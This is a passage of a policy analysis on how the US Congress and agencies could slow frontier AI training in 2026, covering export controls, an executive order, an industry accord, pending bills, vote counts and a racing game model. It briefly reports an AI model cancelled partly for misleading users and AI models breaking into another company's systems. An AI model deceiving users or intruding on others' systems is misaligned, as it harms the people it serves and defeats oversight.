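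In June 2026 the export bureau showed that it could do far more than the other agencies. RedState's *Trump Administration Slaps Export Controls on Anthropic's Two Newest AI Models* (2026) cites an official who told Axios that the administration had first asked Anthropic to hold back its new models and that the company had declined. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5. In it he threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", according to the Miami Herald. Anthropic could not tell which customers were foreign, so it disabled both models for everyone that evening.

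Lutnick loosened the rule for Mythos on 26 June and withdrew it for both models on 30 June, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Between those dates, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request, though no agency had ordered it to. Altman said he did not mind the testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers", according to TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*.

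Both actions delayed customers. The Anthropic letter could also have slowed the company's own work, because it covered foreign employees, including those in the United States. If Commerce applied the same rule to a model in training, the developer would have to take its foreign researchers off the project until they had licences. Nobody has published how much work Anthropic lost in June, and Lutnick exempted its foreign staff from the Mythos rule after two weeks.

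Lawyers doubt that Commerce had the authority to restrict customers. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that in 2009, 2011 and 2014 the bureau advised that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. Congress is also considering a bill to give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that the bureau does not already have it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* sets out the best counterargument, that a rival can send a model huge numbers of questions and train a copy on the answers. But the essay notes that the bureau does not treat compiled software as a controlled release to foreigners in the United States, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

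According to the same essay, giving someone a model's weights probably does count as releasing technology. Commerce therefore has a stronger case against foreign researchers who handle the weights than against customers who type questions. The researchers also matter more to the speed of development.

Members of Congress responded to the episode by questioning the restrictions rather than asking for more delays. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick for his legal authority, his technical evidence and his criteria for restoring access, according to the Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo's *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026). Five Democratic senators were still asking about the legal authority on 3 August. The Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models* (2026)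 reports that they complained that the administration's "ad hoc and unpredictable approach" was hurting American competitiveness. An agency that acted on this complaint would restrict models more predictably, and perhaps less often.

### The executive order on early access

Ten days before the Anthropic letter, Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking ability. A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and may consult the government on who those partners should be. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days.

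Even a developer that uses the whole 30 days may lose less than a month, because it can run its own tests at the same time. If those tests take 20 days, the government's review adds at most ten days. The order also covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that is unusually good at AI research but mediocre at hacking could fall below the NSA's threshold.

Agencies met the 1 August deadline for a detailed framework but did not publish it. People briefed at the White House told Axios that it excludes open models and defines neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national security risk". Excluding open models is odd because a developer cannot recall them once people have downloaded them, whereas it can withdraw a closed model after release.

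Every part of the framework is formally voluntary. A White House official told CNBC that companies still decide when and how widely to release their models, according to Reporter.gr's *Ο Τραμπ παίρνει στα χέρια του την «πύλη» της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026) predicts that participation will be close to mandatory in practice, because a company that stays out risks its reputation and closer national security scrutiny. This prediction seems right given what happened to Anthropic in June. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, considers pre-release model reviews reasonable but wants public thresholds and time limits, like those export rules have long had for encryption and computer hardware.

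A committee could find out which companies took part in the framework, how long each review lasted, and whether officials ever asked for a delay. Members can read the classified test results in a secure room. The non-profit Protect Democracy has sued to obtain the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, according to Semafor, but a committee does not need that law. It could also ask the companies that saw the framework for their notes.

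### The accord and its deadlines

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new name for AI. The companies promised the internal controls, oversight team, outside auditor and board committee described earlier. Trump called the accord morally binding, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets no common testing method and that the government does not appoint the auditors. Each company can therefore choose its auditor and, to a large extent, what the auditor checks.

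The companies agreed to dates on 3 December, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*:

- by 31 December 2026, form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place;
- by 31 January 2027, have minimum standards for those controls;
- also by 31 January, "aim to" have the board committee meet to review compliance.

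None of these steps requires a company to pause if the auditor finds a problem. The accord could still help Congress because it will produce new records. The auditors' contracts and findings and the board committees' minutes will start to accumulate just as Democratic chairs gain subpoena power. A government task force created on 4 October is also due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about 1 February, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

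If a company falsely advertised that an independent auditor had checked its models, the FTC could treat the claim as deceptive, but it would be punishing the false statement, not the speed of training.

### Budgets, nominees and auditors

In its annual spending bills, Congress can forbid an agency to spend anything on a particular activity, or give it more money for one. The appropriations committees also publish reports with instructions that are not legally binding, but agencies usually follow them because the same members write the next budget.

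Congress can effectively block an activity that requires a licence by refusing to fund the licensing work. Since 1992 it has barred the federal firearms bureau from spending money on applications from people with convictions who want their gun rights back. The law still let them apply, but the bureau could not process their applications. Congress could similarly stop chip exports to China by forbidding Commerce to spend money on the export licences. It cannot use this method to stop a training run, because the developer needs no licence and there is no licensing office to defund.

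Congress could instead pay for more testers at CAISI. More staff would probably shorten reviews, though they might also find more reasons for a company to wait. Congress also can't be sure that the administration will spend the money, because the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found several times in 2025 that the administration had unlawfully withheld funds.

Any spending condition is part of a law, so Trump could veto it. But he needs a spending bill to keep the government open and may accept a condition he dislikes.

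The Senate can reject nominees without the president's agreement, and from January its 56 Democrats can do so alone, since confirmation takes a simple majority. They could also demand a commitment before confirming a nominee. In 1973 senators made Elliot Richardson promise to appoint a special prosecutor for Watergate before they confirmed him as attorney general, and he kept the promise. Senators could similarly ask the next nominee to head the export bureau to commit to publishing the framework.

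A single senator can also place a hold on a nominee by refusing the unanimous consent that lets the Senate confirm someone quickly. In April 2025, Ron Wyden placed a hold on Trump's nominee to run CISA until the agency released a report on weak security at telephone companies. CISA said in July that it would release the report, after the Senate had also voted to require it. Holds work better for getting a document released than for changing a policy, and the president can often leave an acting official in the job. CAISI's director does not need Senate confirmation. According to Tom's Hardware, one director, the former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, lost the job after four days because White House officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic.

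GAO can audit CAISI or the export bureau at a committee's request. It has a legal right to agency records, but its right to a private company's records mostly depends on federal contracts. Its reviews often take a year or more. If GAO began reviewing CAISI's tests of 2026 models in January, developers would have replaced those models by the time Congress received the results.

### What the courts rule out

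A committee cannot give itself a veto over an agency's decisions. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a provision that allowed either chamber of Congress to overturn the attorney general's decision to let a person stay in the country. The Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure through both chambers and sending it to the president.

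The AI Overwatch Act, now before Congress, would treat advanced chips more like weapons and let Congress block sales to countries such as China. But after *Chadha*, a binding block needs a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Congress has never stopped an arms sale that way. It passed resolutions against sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates in 2019, but Trump vetoed them and the Senate failed to override the vetoes. Congress can still require an agency to notify it and wait, say, 30 days before acting, which gives members time to object.

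*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) limits what agencies can do with old laws. Since 1984, judges had generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court told them to decide for themselves what the statute means. If a committee persuaded the FTC to treat a risky training run as an unfair business practice, the developer could ask a court to reject the agency's reading of the law and would have a good chance of winning.

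The export bureau has more protection from court challenges, because Congress exempted most of its decisions from the usual law on judicial review. A company may also decide not to sue. An Anthropic customer challenged the June letter in court, but Anthropic complied and negotiated. De Mooy suspects that developers expect to be worse off if they resist than if they comply. An agency with doubtful authority can therefore delay a release for some weeks, about as long as most of the delays in 2026.

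### Do federal contracts give Congress leverage?

Congress ended Boeing's supersonic airliner project by cutting off its funding. Customers and investors fund frontier AI, so Congress would have to use the money that agencies spend as customers. In 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. That maximum is about 0.25 per cent of the $81 billion Anthropic raised in its November share sale. It is also a third of the $600 million that a six-week delay cost the developer in the invented example above, so a company in that position would give up the contract rather than accept the delay.

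A recent case suggests that losing federal contracts would not slow a leading AI developer much. In March 2026, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to lower its safeguards on autonomous weapons, and the administration planned to phase out the government's use of Anthropic's tools over six months. A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September. Anthropic kept releasing models, and METR found that its progress had accelerated. However, this is only one company at a time of very strong commercial demand. The Pentagon was also using its leverage to get fewer restrictions on a model.

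Congress could use contract terms for smaller goals, such as requiring any company that sells AI to the government to admit outside evaluators or report incidents. Companies might accept these terms because complying would be easy. Congress could attach similar terms to leases of federal land for data centres. A developer that depended on such a site would have more to lose than one with a single Pentagon contract.

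### The Nvidia inquiry

Congress has more leverage over Nvidia, which needs Commerce licences to sell its advanced chips to China. In December 2025 the administration agreed to allow sales of one of these chips, the H200. The House Foreign Affairs Committee revealed in November that, by the end of May, the administration had approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback*. Investigators had suspected since 2024 that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, was diverting Nvidia chips to China, though Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

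Republican committee chairs asked Jensen Huang for a briefing on 4 November, and he resigned a week later. On 12 November the chairs gave him until 8 p.m. the next day to accept an interview "or a subpoena will be issued", according to The Vanguard USA's *House Chairs Set Nov. 13 Deadline for Huang, Nvidia Counsel* (2026). They also invited Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export bureau, to a hearing. Democrats opened inquiries into the chip approvals and into whether Nvidia had interfered with the Megaspeed investigation.

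The executive branch partly resisted Congress. WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026) reports that Trump lobbied Nvidia's board, which reinstated Huang after eleven days, and that the White House gave Huang guidance on his testimony. But Lutnick agreed to testify to the Senate Banking Committee on 10 December. Prosecutors also sent new subpoenas to Nvidia, which is a witness in smuggling cases, though The Straits Times' *US Department of Justice sent Nvidia subpoenas* reports that some of their demands were months old, so Congress did not start those investigations.

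Huang answered questions under oath for nearly twelve hours on 1 December. In the 253-page record, he answered "I do not recall" 138 times and "I don't know" 122 times, according to EconoTimes' *House Panels Release Huang Record, Urge Export-Control Law by Year-End* (2026). But he accepted that some American AI chips had been diverted to China, which he had previously denied.

The next day, Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, told the committee more about the government. According to the committee's summary, Commerce had shown Nvidia its proposed conditions for the chip sales, and Nvidia had collected edits from Alibaba and ByteDance, two of the Chinese companies that wanted to buy the chips. Kessler then asked Teter to present the Chinese companies' views to American agencies. By questioning a company, the committee learned how an agency worked, and it could investigate the secret framework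 for frontier models the same way.

Nvidia also changed its conduct. It created posts for a chief compliance officer and a head of global intelligence, and its board set up a committee on export controls, according to Tom's Guide's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang grilled by Congress over AI chip smuggling*. It also stopped shipping the H200 to China, although it had licences to do so. Stopping may have lost Nvidia little revenue, because it had already told investors in August that the Chinese government was restricting the sales, as HeadTopics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang urges Congress to allow some chip sales* (2026) reports. The scandal and the fall in Nvidia's share price, as well as the committees, were putting pressure on the company to make these changes.

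The chairs want Congress to add four bills on chip exports to the annual defence bill. A measure giving American chip buyers priority was dropped from the previous year's defence bill after Huang met Trump, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. This time, the Republican leaders of both chambers have spoken favourably of new limits.

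None of this slows American developers. Stricter export controls are meant to hold back their Chinese rivals, and chips that Nvidia cannot sell in China may go to data centres in the United States. If American developers are short of chips, the most forceful technology inquiry of 2026 could help them train their next models sooner.

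## What would a law to slow frontier AI require, and can one pass?

A congressional committee can question executives, but Congress needs a law to make a developer stop training. That law would need a trigger clear enough for a judge to apply, an official with the authority to block training, and a penalty larger than the cost of complying. It would also need to let the company challenge the official's decision in court.

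Members of Congress introduced several such bills in 2026. None appears to have left committee, and any that Congress has not passed by 3 January will lapse. The table compares the three main bills with three proposals not yet introduced as bills.

| Proposal | Trigger | Who could say no | Penalty | What it could slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders–Casar ban and pause | Training on 10^25 operations or more | A new Department of AI | Up to 20 years in prison; loss of the right to operate | Training and release |
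| FRONTIER Act | "Imminent catastrophic risk" from a model above 10^26 operations | The commerce secretary | Up to $10 million a day; criminal charges if wilful | Training and release, in an emergency |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Loss of control, or at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage | Homeland Security | Up to $20 million a day | Use after release |
| Senator Cantwell's framework | Models that could cause catastrophic harm | Auditors applying federal standards | Not set | Release |
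| Representative Trahan's CLAIM Act draft | Harm from conduct that would be illegal for a person | A court, afterwards | Damages | Neither |
| Amodei's five principles | New frontier models | Government, advised by testers | Not set | Training and release |

### A ban and a pause

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, goes furthest. It would permanently ban superintelligence and immediately pause work on "advanced" systems. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) gives the threshold as 10^25 operations. Epoch AI has estimated that training GPT-4, released in 2023, took about twice that many, so the pause would cover every frontier model and many older ones.

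The pause would last until a new cabinet department was fully staffed and had written its rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before developing a model and get approval before deploying it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Nobody can say how long the staffing and rule-writing would take. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, and the Senate did not confirm its first director until July 2013. Even a one-year pause would set a developer back by up to 52 weeks, compared with the six weeks Anthropic announced. But a president who disliked the pause could end it early by staffing the department quickly and approving weak rules.

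Regulators can check a compute threshold fairly easily, but superintelligence is much harder to define. Sanders and Casar's early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included systems that "match or exceed" people across "a broad range" of tasks. A prosecutor could have argued that existing models qualified. The bill they introduced required a system to exceed people across most domains or be able to destroy or disempower humanity, according to the press release in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

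The bill also bans systems with certain "precursor" traits, including, according to Roll Call, the capacity to deceive humans. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it misled users, so the ban might already cover some current models. After *Loper Bright*, judges would make the final decision on what such terms mean.

Other proposals have the same difficulty. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of another federal framework, points out that there are no agreed tests for recursive self-improvement or loss of control. It also notes that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, officials still haven't settled which incidents must be reported. A compute threshold avoids this problem of definition, but it measures the size of a training run rather than the danger of the model.

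The new department could also order a dangerous system off the internet, and violators could forfeit their intellectual property, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Several employees of AI companies support the bill, including an OpenAI safety researcher quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The Alliance for Secure AI, a group that wants binding rules, praised the sponsors but asked for something "more measured".

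In March, Sanders had introduced a separate Senate bill, *S. 4214* (2026), to halt construction of new data centres until Congress passed AI safeguards. Developers could keep training on the chips they have, but they would eventually lack the data-centre capacity for larger training runs.

### Emergency powers

The FRONTIER Act, led by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, mostly requires paperwork. Large developers would have to publish safety frameworks, pay for annual audits and report serious incidents. Those with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years would also have to hire a licensed outside verifier. None of these duties would require a company to delay developing or releasing a model.

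Section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), by contrast, would let the commerce secretary suspend a model's "development, deployment, or internal use" after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. The secretary could issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, then a final order lasting 90. Together they could stop a training run for 135 days, more than three times Anthropic's delay, and the secretary could renew the final order after a new finding. By default, an order would also cover new models trained largely on the restricted model's outputs, which would close one obvious loophole.

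According to Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the developer could demand a quick hearing at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to federal court in Washington. The other proposals contain less detail about court review, but companies can usually challenge a federal agency's final decision in court under general administrative law.

The bill's trigger is narrow because it defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Very fast improvement in a model would not qualify by itself. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that supports the bill, wants the government to be able to press companies to fix problems earlier.

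The Act might even reduce the government's power to delay models. According to Trahan's summary, Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophe. If a court thought the June export order against Anthropic was based on fear of such a catastrophe, Commerce could not repeat it without the finding and the hearing. Officials could also raise the compute threshold but not lower it, even though developers keep learning to do more with less compute.

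The AI Kill Switch Act, from Reps. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would require developers to keep the technical ability to shut down models already in use. Homeland Security could order developers to slow a model down or shut it down completely, or to do something in between, according to Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* lists the incidents that would allow such an order.

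The bill applies to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a model, but a model brings in no revenue while it is being trained. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* describes the orders as a response to harm from a "deployed" model. OpenAI had not released the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, so the bill might not cover a repeat of the accident its sponsors cite.

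The size of the fines also matters. In the invented example used earlier, a six-week delay cost a developer $600 million, or about $14 million a day. That company would save money by paying the FRONTIER Act's maximum fine for a single violation and avoiding the delay, but not by paying the Kill Switch Act's. The FRONTIER Act's criminal penalties therefore matter, because a chief executive can't treat prosecution as a business expense.

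### Rules on release and liability

Senator Cantwell, the likely Commerce Committee chair, published a six-part framework in October. Federal scientists would set safety standards, and independent auditors would check that developers met them before release, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal had already proposed mandatory testing at the Department of Energy before a model goes on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

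Both plans could postpone a release, but the developer could use the unreleased model to build the next one in the meantime. The delay might still slow training if the developer needed the new model's revenue to buy chips.

Trahan's CLAIM Act draft would let people sue a developer when its system causes harm by doing something that would be unlawful for a person. It would not give anyone the power to block a system before it causes harm. A developer that expected large damages might test longer before release, but as under existing liability law, a model still in training usually hasn't harmed anyone who could sue.

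### How much would a waiting period slow a developer?

In June Anthropic asked for government power to block dangerous deployments, in the framework that accompanied Amodei's essay. By the end of November Amodei wanted rules that reach further back, into training and internal use. Common Dreams summarises his five principles:

- risk assessments before a company trains a model or uses it internally;
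- independent testing, with government power to block unsafe models;
- embedded evaluators;
- a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model helps to build its successors;
- safety thresholds that a company must meet before advancing further.

The waiting period is the most unusual, and its effect depends on how quickly a developer produces models. As with Anthropic's voluntary wait, researchers would use the previous model in the meantime, so a wait of *w* days costs *w* × (1 − 1/*g*) days if each model makes research *g* times as fast as the last one did. For a developer that would otherwise finish a model every *R* days, the cycle now takes

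*R* + *w* × (1 − 1/*g*)

days. The formula holds as long as the wait ends before the next model is ready, which means that *w* is no more than *g* × *R*. The table gives the new length of the cycle in days for a fast developer and a slower one.

| Wait | 75-day cycle, *g* = 1.2 | 75-day cycle, *g* = 2 | 180-day cycle, *g* = 1.2 | 180-day cycle, *g* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75 | 75 | 180 | 180 |
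| 60 days | 85 | 105 | 190 | 210 |
| 90 days | 90 | 120 | 195 | 225 |

Developers would lose time on every model, so the slowdown would last. Over two years, the fast developer would normally finish nearly ten models. It would finish between eight and nine with a 60-day wait and a modest speed-up, and six with a 90-day wait and *g* = 2. The slower developer would lose the same number of days per model, but a smaller share of its time.

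The rule would slow development very little in several situations. If the new model is no better at research than the old one, *g* is 1 and the wait causes no delay. If a shortage of chips is holding up the next training run, faster researchers wouldn't help much. If a company already tests its models before using them internally, only the days the law adds to that testing period would slow it down. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, so a 60-day law would add 46 days, which would set it back about eight days per model at *g* = 1.2.

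The law would also need careful wording. If it covered only models that advance the frontier, a developer in second place might escape it, and the leader could divide one large improvement into several small ones. Outsiders can't see which model a company's researchers are using, so someone inside the company, such as an embedded evaluator, would have to check.

Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI called the proposed waits "too fast" and said progress could still accelerate dramatically. The arithmetic partly supports him. A 60-day wait allows about six rounds a year in which one model helps to build the next, while a 75-day cycle allows fewer than five. A 90-day wait allows about four. Neither wait limits how much AI improves in each round.

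Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, object to approving models one by one. They argue that scientists cannot reliably predict what a model will do, so approval could make dangerous work seem safe. That criticism applies equally to Cantwell's audits and the FRONTIER Act's verifiers.

### Counting the votes

If every Democrat supported a bill and every member voted, sponsors would need the following Republican votes in the new Congress. The House figures assume Republicans win both Louisiana runoffs.

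| Route | Republican senators needed | Republican representatives needed | Could the president block it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bill | 4, to reach 60 | 0 | Yes |
| Overriding a veto | 11, to reach 67 | 30, to reach 290 | No |
| Budget reconciliation | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Attachment to a must-pass bill | Usually 4 | 0 | Yes, but at a cost |

Each Democrat who votes no raises these numbers by one, except where Democrats have votes to spare. The FRONTIER Act had three Republican sponsors when Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) announced it. That is a tenth of the number an override would need in the House alone. No Republican is known to have joined the Sanders–Casar bill.

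Budget reconciliation lets the Senate pass tax and spending measures by simple majority. Senate rules exclude provisions whose budget effects are merely incidental, so a tax might qualify, but a licence requirement for AI training probably wouldn't. National Law Review reports that senior Democrats on the tax committees want to tax AI and data centres, and to stop companies from deducting the cost of new equipment so quickly. These changes could slow training somewhat by making chips more expensive, but Trump could veto a reconciliation bill too.

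Attaching a measure to a must-pass bill looks more promising. Congress passes a defence authorisation every year, usually in December, and a president who vetoes it over one provision holds up the rest. Trump vetoed the bill in December 2020, partly because it did not repeal a law that shields online platforms from lawsuits, and both chambers overrode him within ten days. It was the only override of his first term, and it succeeded because most Republicans wanted the defence bill.

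The sponsors would still have to persuade the members who negotiate the final text. If the FRONTIER Act passed as part of the end-of-2027 bill, large developers would have until about December 2028 to publish their frameworks. Trump leaves office in January 2029, so for about the law's first thirteen months, his commerce secretary would decide whether to use the emergency powers.

### Trump and the parties

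Trump told the United Nations in September that his government would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (November 2026) later quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they do not leave America far behind China. But two weeks after that he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. He might therefore sign a law on reporting or emergency shutdowns, but signing a pause would contradict nearly everything he has said about AI.

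Democrats do not agree on a pause either. According to MeriTalk, Representative Yassamin Ansari wants a pause to be the party's first priority in January, and Casar publicly agreed. Cantwell's framework does not include one. Other Democrats prefer liability, federal charters for AI companies, or a regulator like the Food and Drug Administration.

The Republicans are split too. Hawley wants testing and liability, Obernolte wants audits, and Jace Yarbrough, newly elected in Texas, talks mainly about beating China. Gold and Wu (2026) report in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that Mike Johnson, the outgoing speaker, favours a "partnership" with the companies.

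In September, senators from both parties agreed in principle on AI safety legislation but left to campaign without advancing a comprehensive package. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that a bipartisan group of senators might introduce a safety bill within a week. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their own bill. OpenAI supported the talks in the Senate Commerce Committee, but Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups worried that the result would let the industry police itself.

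### Voters and money

In an October survey that National Law Review cites, 66 per cent of registered voters wanted more AI regulation. An NBC exit poll found that 65 per cent of Democrats and 39 per cent of Republicans called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Neither result shows that voters want slower training, because some may want regulation over concerns about chatbots and children, and the exit poll combined AI with data centres, which many people dislike for their effect on electricity bills. Still, if 39 per cent of Republican voters care this much, their representatives have some reason to negotiate.

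The AI industry has spent heavily on lobbying and elections. Meta alone spent more than $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025. In August 2025, investors and executives, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, launched Leading the Future, a political fund with over $100 million in commitments that supports candidates who favour light national rules. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a rival group, Public First Action, which backs candidates who want AI safeguards. These are early figures, not totals for the election, and the size of the Democratic victory makes it hard to tell what either side's spending achieved.

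Lobbyists may have more influence over the wording of a bill than over who sits in Congress. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, noted that the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted was an industry draft from October. That draft would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only when catastrophe was imminent. Amodei now promises to make his five principles a top priority. Bullock predicts that Anthropic will keep opposing strong laws. An easy way to check, he suggests, would be to write the bill Amodei describes and ask the company whether it supports it.

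### What the states require, and preemption

State laws already set some rules for frontier developers, but none slows training. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical incidents, generally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour reporting deadline and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day and, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of these developers, starting in 2028.

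California nearly went further in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. The bill would have barred developers from training a model until they had the ability to shut it down, and from releasing one that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

Congress could even remove existing state rules through preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. In 2025 House Republicans passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. An attempt to put preemption in that year's defence bill also failed. In December Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, though the order cannot cancel a state law by itself.

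The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's summary lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of what the Act targets. States could still protect children and regulate how businesses use AI. A state limit on training falls outside the three areas as the summary lists them, but developers would surely argue in court that it conflicts with federal law.

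National Law Review expects preemption to become far less likely under the new majorities, because Democrats generally want federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed. The companies and many Republicans want one national standard, so Democrats could offer some preemption in return for federal power over training. If Democrats accepted preemption in return for disclosure rules alone, they would give up the states' freedom to go further and gain little control over the pace of development.

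### Would a crisis change the votes?

National Law Review doubts that Congress will pass a comprehensive AI law before the 2028 election unless there is a major incident. It gives bills on children's online safety and chip exports the best chance of passing. Events since the summer of 2026 support that view. After OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems, members of both parties demanded action, but nearly five months later Congress has passed no frontier AI law.

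But those accidents killed nobody, and a worse one might have a different effect. Congress passed accounting reform only after a second, larger scandal. The energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001, but reform was still stuck in the Senate the following June, when the telephone company WorldCom admitted to a larger fraud. President Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act 35 days later, although his administration had resisted some of its stricter provisions. The final votes were 423–3 and 99–0, far above the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto.

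The drafters of that law had written most of it before the second scandal, and AI bills could also be ready before a crisis. The draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, and Lieu and Moran introduced the bill ten days later. Bills written before a crisis also limit what Congress can pass quickly. Of the three main bills, the two with Republican sponsors give officials emergency powers, while Hawley and Blumenthal's bill requires testing before release. A hurried Congress would therefore probably let officials stop a dangerous model but let companies set the normal pace of training.

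## Would an American slowdown hold if rivals kept going?

A law passed by Congress would not bind a developer in Hangzhou. Dario Amodei treats this as the limit of his own proposal. *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* (Qian) quotes his warning that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects "will pull ahead". American companies have the same problem with each other. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) notes that each company can slow only its own work.

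### The race as a game

Suppose two identical developers, A and B, each choose whether to slow down or carry on. The invented scores below show how good each outcome is for a company, counting its profits and its risk of disaster. A's score comes first.

| | B slows | B carries on |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A carries on | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both companies would rather slow down together than race. But A scores one point more by racing, whether or not B slows down. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B slows down, and 1 instead of 0 if B races. B reasons the same way, so both race and score 1. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

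A law can change the result by penalizing companies that keep racing. With a penalty of two points, A would score 2 by racing while B slows, and −1 if both raced. Slowing is then better whatever the other company does, so neither has to trust the other. Any expected penalty above one point is enough, so a two-point fine works if the chance of being caught is more than half.

If the companies are afraid of what they are building, something weaker than a law may be enough. Suppose A thinks racing alone is so dangerous that it is worth only 2. A would then rather slow down if B does, and carry on only if B carries on. In this version a promise can hold, provided each company can see that the other is keeping it. The chief executives' statements in September fit this version fairly well, though such statements are weak evidence of what the companies would do. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei,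 2026) calls embedded evaluators the key step for making any such commitment verifiable.

At present rivals can see very little. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for the training run it has postponed. One partial check is Anthropic's securities filing of 26 October, since lying in such a document carries legal risk. In it, Anthropic had already told investors that it had "recently" chosen to delay pretraining by more than a month. The filing also shows that Anthropic made the decision before the midterms, so the Democrats' victory cannot have caused it.

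A company that has committed to spending heavily on computing power has more to lose by slowing down while its rivals continue. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic signed agreements for up to $517 billion of computing power in the eleven months to August 2026.

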